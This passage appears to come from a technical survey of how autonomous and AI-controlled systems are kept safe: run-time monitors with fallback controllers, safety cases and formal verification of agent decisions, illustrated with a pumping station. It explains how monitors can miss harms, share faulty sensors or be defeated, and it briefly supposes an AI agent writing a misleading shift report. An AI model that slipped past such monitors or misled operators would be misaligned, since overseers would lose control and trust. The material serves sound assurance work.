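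Timing needs particular care. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the monitor and fallback must run in every control cycle. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of recovery.

The fallback can also make things worse. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk fell about three times as often with an insufficiently competent recovery controller as with none. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that can use a fallback nobody has verified in advance, because it checks the fallback while the system runs. The paper proves that the system remains safe even if both controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.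 This widens the choice of fallback but makes the run-time checks more important.

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can change the controller without repeating the safety proof, and ASTM lists upgrades after certification among the benefits of this approach. This is attractive for AI agents, whose suppliers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Both also warn that having a monitor does not make a poor controller acceptable. If the controller often relied on the float switch, the switch would need to be more reliable.

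Auditors can count those interventions only if the system records each one. The F-16 system must record data about every automatic recovery. At the pumping station, a useful record would include the level, the inflow, the controller's proposed command, the limit that applied, the time the flow took to stop and the moment when control returned. The stopping times would show that a valve was ageing before it caused a flood. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that logging may itself be a critical function, citing the difficulty of proving conclusively that the British Post Office's Horizon system had failed.

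The number of interventions also matters. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot falls back alongside how often it collides, because a robot that stops constantly may be safe but is not useful. A log of interventions does not show when one should have happened but did not, so the auditor also needs the continuous level readings.

### Flight tests against a hostile pilot

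*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the unverified controller and tried, as instructed, to break the limits. These included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence and a permitted load of 0.2 to 4 g. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

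Guardrails does not switch abruptly from one controller to the other, as the ASTM design does. It blends their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the safe set, and β sets how sharply the filter takes over. Far inside the set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

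Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and the fence, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the fence. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. In some tests it lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

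These results are good evidence that a filter can withstand deliberately bad commands on a real, fast aircraft, but weaker evidence that it is reliable. Even if the scenarios were independent trials, 14 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Most of the assurance must therefore come from the proof, which relies on a model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The developers also evaluated their own system, and they tested it with a human pilot rather than an AI, which might issue more abrupt commands.

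Industrial plants offer less evidence. According to *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), controllers that learn by trial and error remain rare in process control because nobody has a way to certify them. The paper proposes a test for when to use such a controller and when to fall back on a conventional one, but its trials used a simulated paper mill and a standard chemical-plant benchmark.

### Harms that no limit describes

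A monitor can enforce only what it can measure. Suppose the controller holds the tank at 85 percent all week. This breaks no limit on the level, but some of the water may go stale. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a real utility whose operators fill the storage before peak demand, then let it fall through the day so that fresh water replaces old.

Defenders of the boundary reply that engineers can add a limit when they discover such a harm. The station could install a chlorine sensor, or require the level to fall below 70 percent once a day. This works for stale water, but it is harder when detecting the harm requires understanding a scene. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, where a monitor that must recognise other vehicles may need the same kind of machine learning as the controller it guards. They suggest several layers of guards with different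 designs, ending in conventionally engineered ones.

An AI agent may also have outputs that no physical limit covers. If the agent runs the pumps and also writes the shift report, one misleading sentence could cause an operator to close the wrong valve. Defenders can answer that the boundary was meant only to prevent the overflow, and that the owner should restrict or review the agent's other work separately. That is a fair answer, but it means that run-time assurance covers only part of what the agent does.

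### When the monitor shares a faulty sensor

If the level sensor sticks at 62 percent and the monitor uses the same sensor as the controller, both will register 620 cubic metres even as the water overflows, and the log will show no broken limit.

The usual remedy is a separate sensor of a different kind, such as the float switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computing components remain vulnerable to shared faults and design errors, so designers combine different algorithms or types of sensor. ASTM's input manager also checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. If meters show 200 cubic metres an hour entering the tank and 80 leaving, the level should rise by 120 in an hour, so a reading that stays at 620 is suspect. Checking only that the reading lies between 0 and 1,000 would miss the fault.

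Even after a fault is detected, the right response can be unclear, because not acting can carry its own risks. The F-16 system must not start a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This leaves the pilot without automatic protection until the fault clears. At the pumping station, stopping the pumps would prevent a flood, but customers' water use would begin to drain the tank.

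### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Frequent switching ruins pump motors even when the tank's level stays within its limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar gap in simulated driving. When high-level commands were faulty, safety checks on the vehicle's immediate behaviour were not enough to keep its overall mission correct.

The defenders have a good reply, which is to include the running total in the state. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a spacecraft by including its remaining fuel, which every thrust reduces and which must never fall below zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the idea to a water tank. Its monitor stops the tank from overflowing or running dry, and prevents the inflow switch from changing until three time steps after its last change. Software generated the monitor from these rules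 in less than a second, and learning controllers found the best policy sooner with it.

Some harms develop slowly and have no obvious total to count. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that checks on immediate change can miss failures that emerge over several steps, such as a robot losing its balance after a push. The switching rule avoids this error because it predicts the fallback's path, but it still checks only the limits in A. The monitor can count pump starts only after somebody has realised that they matter. The strict view also requires somebody to foresee hazards, though a short list of limits is far easier to write than a specification of every action.

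### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping the pumps does not help when a tank is running dry. The utility in *The Pump Scheduling Problem* must keep its 10-metre-deep storage filled to at least 3 metres so that operators have a reserve for unexpected events.

Even a brief intervention can cause an otherwise successful operation to fail. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studied uncrewed aircraft whose supervisor sometimes took control to avoid a collision, then returned it. In one set of trials, about 47 percent of otherwise successful flights failed with a standard learned controller, compared with 24 to 38 percent with controllers designed to cope with interruptions. Failure includes not reaching the destination, so these figures are not crash rates, but they are a reason to test the return of control as well.

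Defenders reply that a fallback need not be a shutdown. Sha and colleagues intended their safety controller for plants that do not fail safely by themselves. ASTM allows a recovery function to keep the system working at a reduced level, and requires a priority scheme if there are several recovery functions. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* proposes escalating responses in which the robot brakes, then backs up to a position with safe options, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person for help.

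Designers can also specify when the fallback must not act. In the F-16 system, avoiding harm and interference takes priority over preventing collisions, and the system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities, surprising for a collision-avoidance system, was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

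A burst main is still a hard case. If the break drains 300 cubic metres an hour, the tank loses 100 cubic metres an hour even with both pumps at full flow. From 800 cubic metres, it reaches the 60 percent reserve in two hours, and no fallback limited to the pumps can keep it above that level. The safe set for this limit is empty until someone stops the leak. A better fallback would close a valve to isolate the broken pipe, but whether that is safe depends on which homes and hospitals the pipe supplies, and the monitor at the pumping station has no measurements of those.

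## The view that safety must be argued for the whole system in its setting

A specification of the pump controller and a limit on the tank's level both leave out the homes and hospitals that would lose water if a main burst. Some assurance engineers therefore want developers to argue that the whole installation is safe in its surroundings.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after faults of this wider kind. In a page on assurance for the research institute SRI, Rushby explains that software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing first designed it to act only if the g-force had also passed a limit, but later dropped that condition. One faulty sensor could then trigger it in routine flight, and Boeing had not told pilots how it worked. Writing while the investigations were still under way, Rushby concluded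 that the software had probably met its requirements and that the mistakes lay in the design of the whole aircraft.

### Why some engineers prefer a safety case to a checklist

A conventional standard prescribes methods, such as measuring how much of the code the tests ran, and developers comply by carrying them out. This is reasonable if its writers know which methods suit the technology, but for autonomous systems they often do not. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page warns that current standards do not adequately address these systems and that accepted methods of analysis may be impractical for them.

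A safety case gives developers more freedom to choose their methods but also more to prove. They must present a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Safety cases were in use before they were applied to AI. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requests them for infusion pumps, and that international standards recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that Alves and colleagues considered safety cases the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft, but that the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them.

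### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence establishes facts that bear on it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose the owner of the pumping station claims that the tank will not overflow. The evidence is that the float switch cut the power in all 200 tests. The argument is that the pumps are the tank's only source of water, so cutting their power stops it filling. If storm water can also get in, the test results are still correct but the claim no longer follows from them.

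Rushby recommends that reviewers first judge how well the evidence supports each statement about the real system, then use logic to check the reasoning from those statements to the claim above them. Even a mathematical proof is only one item of evidence. Someone must also show that the proof's model matches the real software, that its specification is the right one, and that the operators are running the version the engineers verified.

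Scrutiny of the design also makes operating experience more informative. Suppose a system has met m demands without failing. Rushby cites a deliberately pessimistic calculation in which 90 percent prior confidence that the system has no faults justifies reasonable confidence that it will meet about 10m more without failing. Without that prior confidence, the same record barely justifies expecting another m. Such prior confidence is hard to justify for AI because engineers cannot examine learned components in the traditional way.

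### The operating context and the system's decisions

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous system in eight stages. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in for their own system. The safety case's main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, both inside and outside its operating domain.

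In the first stage, developers establish the operating context by stating what the system does by itself, defining its operating domain and describing the scenarios it may meet there. Too little detail can hide hazards. If the domain of an office robot includes "walls" but not their materials, the developers may overlook translucent walls that its laser sensor cannot detect. At the pumping station, "customer demand" would be too coarse if it did not distinguish demand from morning showers from demand from fire hydrants.

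In the second stage, developers identify hazardous scenarios by analysing the system's decisions. For each decision, they list the true state of the world, the state the system believes it is in, and the options open to it. They then work out what each combination would lead to. Part of the analysis for the pump controller, as it fills the tank before the morning peak, might look like this:

| Tank nearly full | Controller believes it is nearly full | Decision | Outcome |
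|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Run both pumps | Overflow |
| Yes | Yes | Stop both pumps | Safe |
| Yes | No | Run both pumps | Overflow |
| No | Yes | Stop both pumps | Fire reserve may run down |
| No | No | Run both pumps | Safe |

Both overflow rows describe the same hazardous scenario, in which the controller runs both pumps while the tank is nearly full. Hawkins and colleagues leave the controller's belief about the level out of the scenario's definition because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause. The table still helps engineers find remedies. A better sensor would address the overflow with the mistaken belief, but not the one in which the controller had the correct level but still ran both pumps.

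The table grows quickly with the number of facts. One yes/no fact and three options give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 rows, while five such facts give 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail can make the analysis intractable. It is also impossible to list all the options of an AI agent that can write messages or run new code.

The third stage produces a safe operating concept, which consists of a definition of "sufficiently safe", requirements on the behaviour of the whole system, and any narrower operating domains to use after a failure. For example, a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. If a flow meter fails at the pumping station, the controller might keep the level between 70 and 80 percent until someone repairs the meter.

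SACE does not specify how safe a system must be. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British consultation that asked whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority.

### From requirements to hazardous failures

The next three stages build on established safety engineering. In the fourth, developers pass the safety requirements down to subsystems and components, and must show that the resulting requirements preserve the original intent. For example, "keep enough water to fight a fire" might become "keep the level reading above 60 percent". But if the sensor reads ten points too high, the reading could stay above 60 percent while the tank holds too little water.

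Design assurance, the fifth stage, covers how the system will withstand unforeseen conditions, recover from foreseen faults and use run-time monitors. A suitable person who did not work on the design must review it.

A design can meet every requirement and still do something else that is dangerous, so in the sixth stage engineers look for hazardous failures. They apply a list of prompts, such as "more", "less" and "part of", to each part of the design to imagine how it might go wrong. For autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". A level sensor stuck at 62 percent would be erroneous but credible, because an operator who glanced at the reading would see nothing odd. If engineers change the design in response, they must repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced another failure.

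### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

A claim that a system is safe inside its operating domain is of little use if the system cannot tell when it has left. In the seventh stage, developers examine four situations: approaching the edge from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. They consider six possible errors in each, or 24 in all: the system might recognise the edge too early or too late, report an edge that is not there, miss a real one, or hold its conclusion too briefly or too long.

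Sensors often cannot directly detect the boundary of a system's operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain includes rain only up to a certain intensity. The car cannot measure that intensity directly, so it treats the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. A drone that may fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour might use 12 as its limit to leave a margin for error. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so developers may also need simulation and analysis.

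Developers then plan for the time the system spends outside its operating domain. The best response may be to return to the domain, hand control to a person or enter a safe mode. A satellite that has lost contact with the ground, for example, can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. The plan must also cover the transitions, because a ship may be in more danger if its automation hands control to a crew that isn't ready than if it keeps control.

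### Justifying the verification strategy

Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern the eighth stage, verification. Testing can use the real system in its real setting but covers only a sample of situations, while formal verification covers every situation in a mathematical model that may not match the system. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods and recommend combining them with testing.

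The first version of SACE, which the University of York published in July 2022, required developers to document a strategy and give reasons for choosing it. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, also requires them to justify how their verification activities together give adequate coverage. For example, a hundred simulated nights and a proof about the float switch may each be sound, yet leave the failure of a flow meter unchecked.

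The new version also separates the verification plan from the log. The plan sets out the intended tests and the reasons for them, while the log records what people did and when, who was responsible and what went wrong. An auditor can then see, for example, that a developer planned 500 simulated nights but ran only 300. The argument template now includes claims that the testing and analysis were trustworthy.

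SACE covers only work done before deployment, concentrates on individual systems, and leaves machine-learning components to a companion guide. Evidence that it improves safety is limited. The 2022 version said case studies would follow in the coming months, but version 1.1 still describes them as planned. Other projects have nevertheless adopted its ideas. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts them to trains still at the concept stage, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes a York framework that builds on SACE and extends to frontier AI models.

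### How UL 4600 and SCSC-153B differ

UL 4600, an American standard, also requires a safety case but is written for vehicles. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, along with any infrastructure, services and support processes their safety depends on. Developers work through long lists of prompts and must add their own. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. SACE has fewer reminders of what might go wrong than UL 4600 but more guidance on how to build the argument.

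SCSC-153B is a set of objectives rather than a procedure. Developers need evidence that they have met each objective but may structure their argument in any way. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) organised the objectives into three levels: the computation, the architecture that connects it to the rest of the system, and the complete platform. For the pumps, these might be the planner's search, the checks on its sensors and commands, and the station's effects on the town. In 2022, the club did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use". The club's later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), keeps the same aims.

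### A short argument for the pumping station

Suppose the owner claims that the station is sufficiently safe to supply the town under the goal-directed controller. A short case might rest on four claims:

1. The developers have identified the important hazards. Their evidence is a review with the station's operators and a search of its incident records.
2. The tank does not overflow inside the operating domain. The evidence is a proof about the run-time monitor, measurements of the valve's closing time and tests of the float switch.
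3. The fire reserve stays above 60 percent inside the operating domain. The evidence is a simulation of the planner against a year of recorded demand.
4. The station recognises when it has left the operating domain, and stays safe outside it. The evidence is a simulation of the three burst mains in the station's records.

The fourth claim is the weakest. At two in the morning, customers normally use 40 cubic metres an hour. If a main bursts then and releases another 150, the outflow rises to 190. The two pumps together can deliver 200, so the controller can keep the tank level steady by running both. By six o'clock, 600 cubic metres would have poured into the street while the tank stayed within its limits.

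The developers could add a rule that the station has left its domain whenever the outflow exceeds the forecast by 60 cubic metres an hour for ten minutes. This would catch the burst, but fire crews drawing 150 cubic metres an hour from the hydrants would produce the same reading. Closing the valve would stop the leak after a burst, but during a fire it would leave the crews without water.

The evidence is also limited. Even if the rule would have caught all three recorded bursts, it could still miss up to 63 percent of bursts, at 95 percent confidence. Engineers could run more tests by opening hydrants, and 59 successes in a row would bring that upper limit below 5 percent. But they would then have to argue that an open hydrant resembles a broken pipe, even though a pipe may fail slowly.

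One weak claim limits the whole case. Suppose reviewers are 95, 99, 95 and 60 percent confident in the four claims. The main claim depends on all four, so confidence in it should be no higher than 60 percent. If no two of the claims could be false together, the doubts add up to 51 percent and confidence falls to 49 percent. More tests of the float switch would barely change either figure.

A better remedy might be for the fire service to agree to telephone the duty operator whenever it opens a hydrant. This costs little and requires no change to the controller. It shows why people who hold this view want the safety argument to include the setting, although the call then becomes another assumption that somebody has to check.

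### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes the system as it was when its developers studied it, but the system and its surroundings change. For example, an ageing valve at the station would weaken the second claim even though the document had not changed.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose linking each claim to the assumptions and evidence that support it. Monitors check those assumptions during operation. If one fails, or if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first based on its cost and importance for safety.

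One example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down if the dose passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. Researchers used two formal verification tools to check the robot's behaviour and the probabilities of different outcomes. Software rewrites the relevant part of the safety case whenever the probability results change.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, and the monitoring and change management are still proposals. Engineers must still link the results of the other tool by hand. Automatically rewriting the argument keeps it consistent with the latest results but does not establish that the model still resembles the robot.

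Updates are a particular problem for AI agents. Lee and colleagues note that an outside supplier may change the underlying model without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the version engineers assessed. They propose connecting safety claims to live measurements and updating the safety case after each round of testing or monitoring. If an AI agent ran the pumps, engineers would have to reassess the third and fourth claims after a model change, because those claims depend on how the controller behaves. The second claim would need less work because the monitor and float switch would not have changed.

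### Bias, thin evidence and dependent assessors

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so someone who sets out to show that the pumps are safe may collect a lot of evidence about ordinary nights and never consider hydrants. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms of the method, along with poor guidance on building arguments, reliance on the surrounding regulatory culture and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

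Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they report that safety cases have worked well for traditional systems but work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their remedy includes a systematic search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that safety-case authors can do this by writing counter-cases against their own claims.

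*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. For example, a recorded burst that the outflow rule would have missed rebuts the claim that the station recognises bursts, while learning that engineers ran every hydrant test in the daytime undercuts it.

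*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an open defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it. Developers must refute the defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. At the pumping station, the confusion between fires and bursts would leave the owner's main claim unsupported until somebody dealt with it. The paper also recommends a way to investigate defeaters found after deployment, starting with the most significant.

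Searching for defeaters is a good way to counter confirmation bias, provided the search is honest. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a confidence measure that reports how many of the known defeaters the developers have resolved. A team that resolved 38 of the 40 defeaters it thought of would look worse than a team that thought of only three and resolved them all, although the first team probably understands its system better. The measure also gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one.

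Another objection is that the argument can claim more than the evidence supports. One of SACE's templates includes the claim that developers have identified all the hazardous scenarios, yet the guidance accepts that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. Defenders can reply that the templates also require a separate argument for confidence in the list of hazards. A reviewer can then see where the evidence is thin and more easily challenge an excessive claim, though this safeguard still depends on someone making the challenge.

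The assessor may be poorly placed to judge the safety case, because the developer writes it, chooses the tests and often pays for the review. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems may need reviewers from another organisation, but accept colleagues of the designers for lower-risk ones. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), changed the term "self-audit" to "self-assessment", which more accurately describes a check by the developer's own staff. Deciding how much risk to accept also involves a conflict of interest. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's engineers make that judgement, while its passengers and other road users bear the risk.

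Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case, and that a shared registry store the approved versions. This would give assessors more independence and let them compare systems, but they would still rely heavily on evidence the developer had selected. At the pumping station, an outside assessor could reduce that reliance by opening hydrants at times and places the developer did not know in advance.

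## The view that goals and beliefs should be explicit enough to check

An assessor who opens a hydrant can see how the pump controller responds but not why. The response might come from a sound rule about sudden outflow, or from a coincidence in that night's prices. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that an autonomous system must make the right decisions and have good reasons for them. Engineers who agree build the decision-maker so that people can read its goals, beliefs and decision rules, and software can analyse them before the system runs. They usually keep the decision-maker separate from the control loops that move valves and motors.

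### Goals as limits on state variables

Goals in JPL's Mission Data System limit quantities called state variables. These can describe the spacecraft, its surroundings or ground equipment, and they need not be simple numbers. One might be a list of the files in memory. At the pumping station, a goal might keep the tank between 60 and 90 percent full from ten at night until six in the morning. If the fire service asks for at least 70 percent during a drought, the software can merge the two goals into one with a range of 70 to 90 percent.

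The planner and the software that executes the plan both use these limits. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with systems that describe each action separately for planning and execution, so the two descriptions can conflict. Remote Agent had separate models for planning, running scripts and diagnosing faults, and Ingham lists divergence between such models among the problems to be solved in goal-based operation.

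The Mission Data System also separates estimation from control. One component estimates each state and how certain the estimate is, and another acts on that estimate, so a log of the estimates can help an auditor tell a wrong estimate from a wrong response.

When the system fails to meet a goal, its possible responses range from delaying the goal to cancelling every request and entering a safe state. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a heater fails when there is no longer time to warm the transmitter. The software can then switch to a slow emergency transmission that has no temperature goal, but only if engineers have written that alternative.

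### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has a similar structure. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or false. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers give it a library of plans, and it selects among them as its beliefs change.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a BDI language called GWENDOLEN, in which each plan has three parts. A plan for the pumping station might be:

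- **Trigger:** the agent acquires the goal of filling the tank before the morning peak.
- **Guard:** the agent believes that power is cheap and does not believe that the tank is nearly full.
- **Body:** start both pumps.

Each plan is a script, but nobody fixes in advance which plans will run or in what order. The agent keeps trying applicable plans until it believes it has achieved the goal.

Explicit beliefs and guards also make it easier to answer questions about the agent's choices. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. If an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the software can retrieve the belief that an obstacle blocked the way to B. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a point close to a waste drum. The agent tries out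 the instruction internally and reports which rule prevents it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this design. They note that earlier work of this kind relied on debugging features, whose explanations may suit programmers better than operators.

### Checking one property of a pumping agent

Model checking is the automated exploration of every reachable state of a finite model to see whether a stated property can fail. Suppose engineers want to prove that if the pumping agent believes the tank is nearly full, it never selects a plan that adds water. In logical notation, this is:

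□ (B nearly_full → ¬ select add_water)

The square means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

Suppose the agent has three yes/no beliefs: that the tank is nearly full, that power is cheap and that the morning peak is near. The pumps are either running or off, so there are at most 2^4 = 16 states. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every choice the agent could make. After each action, it tries all eight combinations of beliefs the agent might hold next. When it reaches a state it has already explored, it stops following that path, so the search must end.

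Suppose a programmer adds a plan that starts the pumps whenever power is cheap, but leaves the tank level out of the guard. The checker reaches a state in which the agent believes the tank is nearly full and power is cheap, and finds that the agent selects the new plan. It then prints the sequence of steps that led to that state, called a counterexample. The programmer corrects the guard and runs the check again.

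The corrected agent passes but could still flood the road. It might start the pumps at 70 percent and leave them running, because the property restricts only the selection of new plans. Engineers therefore need a second property: if the pumps are running and the agent believes the tank is nearly full, its next action is to stop them. An agent that never pumps satisfies both properties, so engineers also need a third, that the agent eventually adds water if it believes the tank is low. This requires a fourth belief, which doubles the number of possible states to 32.

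### A right choice from a wrong belief

If the level sensor sticks at 62 percent, the agent does not believe the tank is nearly full, so it can start the pumps and flood the road without violating any of these properties. The proof shows that the agent's choice was right given its belief, but not that the belief was true.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They aim to prove that an agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, and they leave the physical effects of its choices to other methods. Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain that no finite model can represent the real world accurately, so a model checker cannot explore everything that might happen there.

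To reach a conclusion about the real tank, engineers must add assumptions, such as that the agent believes the tank is nearly full exactly when it is. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. They prove that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If they also assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still, they can conclude that the robot finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving out of the robot's way. Stating the assumptions separately lets engineers see what they still have to test.

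The definition of "nearly full" also matters. The station's tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, and at full flow another 10 enter after the order to stop. If the software that interprets the sensor defines "nearly full" as 99.5 percent, the agent gives the order at 995 cubic metres and about 5 spill, even though all three properties still hold.

### Verifying a satellite's decisions

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to software for small satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Such satellites circle the Earth in about 90 minutes and are in contact with a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so they have to handle some faults themselves.

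A BDI agent made the high-level decisions. Conventional software calculated routes and controlled the thrusters, and another component translated measurements such as fuel pressure into statements such as "thruster x is broken". Each satellite had to move to its place in the formation and switch to a second fuel line if the first ruptured. The developers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware faults, and on a physical test rig, where people could push the satellites off course.

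They then used a model checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual program instead of a separate model of it. They listed the beliefs that the translating component could supply, and each time the agent acted, AJPF explored the combinations they had selected. The table gives four of the results, which they obtained on a laptop.

| Situation | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
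| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | It eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| One satellite, only thruster x may break, and changing its fuel line always works | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Leader of four satellites | Once it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

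The results for a single satellite assume that the route-planning software supplies a plan on request, and the result for the leader assumes that the other satellites always respond.

The checks found errors that testing had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for some cases in which information changed quickly. For example, it might learn that a thruster was broken after it had abandoned the manoeuvre, or a thruster it had just repaired might break again. The developers added plans for these cases. Like the timing fault in Remote Agent, these errors depended on the order of events, which testers find hard to cover.

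This is good evidence that model checking can find mistakes in software that has already passed its tests, but weaker evidence that the satellites were safe. The developers checked their own system, did not consider corrupted or malicious messages, and left thruster faults out of the checks on the whole formation.

### Adding the results to a safety case

A proof about an agent's choices is more useful when combined with a proof about the machine. Another team had proved that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when it is a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with additional goals, such as reaching the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. A safety case could use both results, along with separate evidence that the car measures the distance correctly.

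*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) uses a different tool for each part of a rover's software. AJPF checks the agent, while other tools check its connection to the environment and the components that carry out its actions. The researchers also used the formal models to decide what run-time monitors should check. For the pumping agent, the level reading is the obvious thing to monitor, because the proof depends on it.

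Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate more of this work. An engineer writes a requirement using a fixed sentence template. Software converts it into a formal statement, sends it to a suitable verification tool and inserts the result into the safety case. When the design changes, the software can repeat the checks and update the evidence, but a person has to rewrite any changed requirements. The case studies include a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

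These checks examine models in RoboChart, a notation for designing robot software, whereas AJPF examines the agent's own program.

### Too many states and too few beliefs

Each additional yes/no belief doubles the number of combinations a checker may have to try. Ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations after every action, and 20 give more than a million. If the work doubled with each belief, a computer a thousand times faster would allow only about ten more. Dennis and colleagues could not extend the third check in the table to all three thrusters in a reasonable time. They describe the technology as very slow and suggest exporting the agent to faster checkers.

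Engineers can reduce the number of states by using coarser categories, such as "low", "normal" and "nearly full" instead of a hundred water levels. The proof then depends more on where they set the boundaries between categories.

A larger difficulty is that the checker tries only the beliefs somebody has listed. If the pumping agent has no belief about burst mains, it can pass every check and still pump water into the street. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose giving the agent a model of its own components so that it can notice some unexpected problems. If a sensor normally sends 20 readings a second and the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that something is wrong. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the normal rate is harder to detect.

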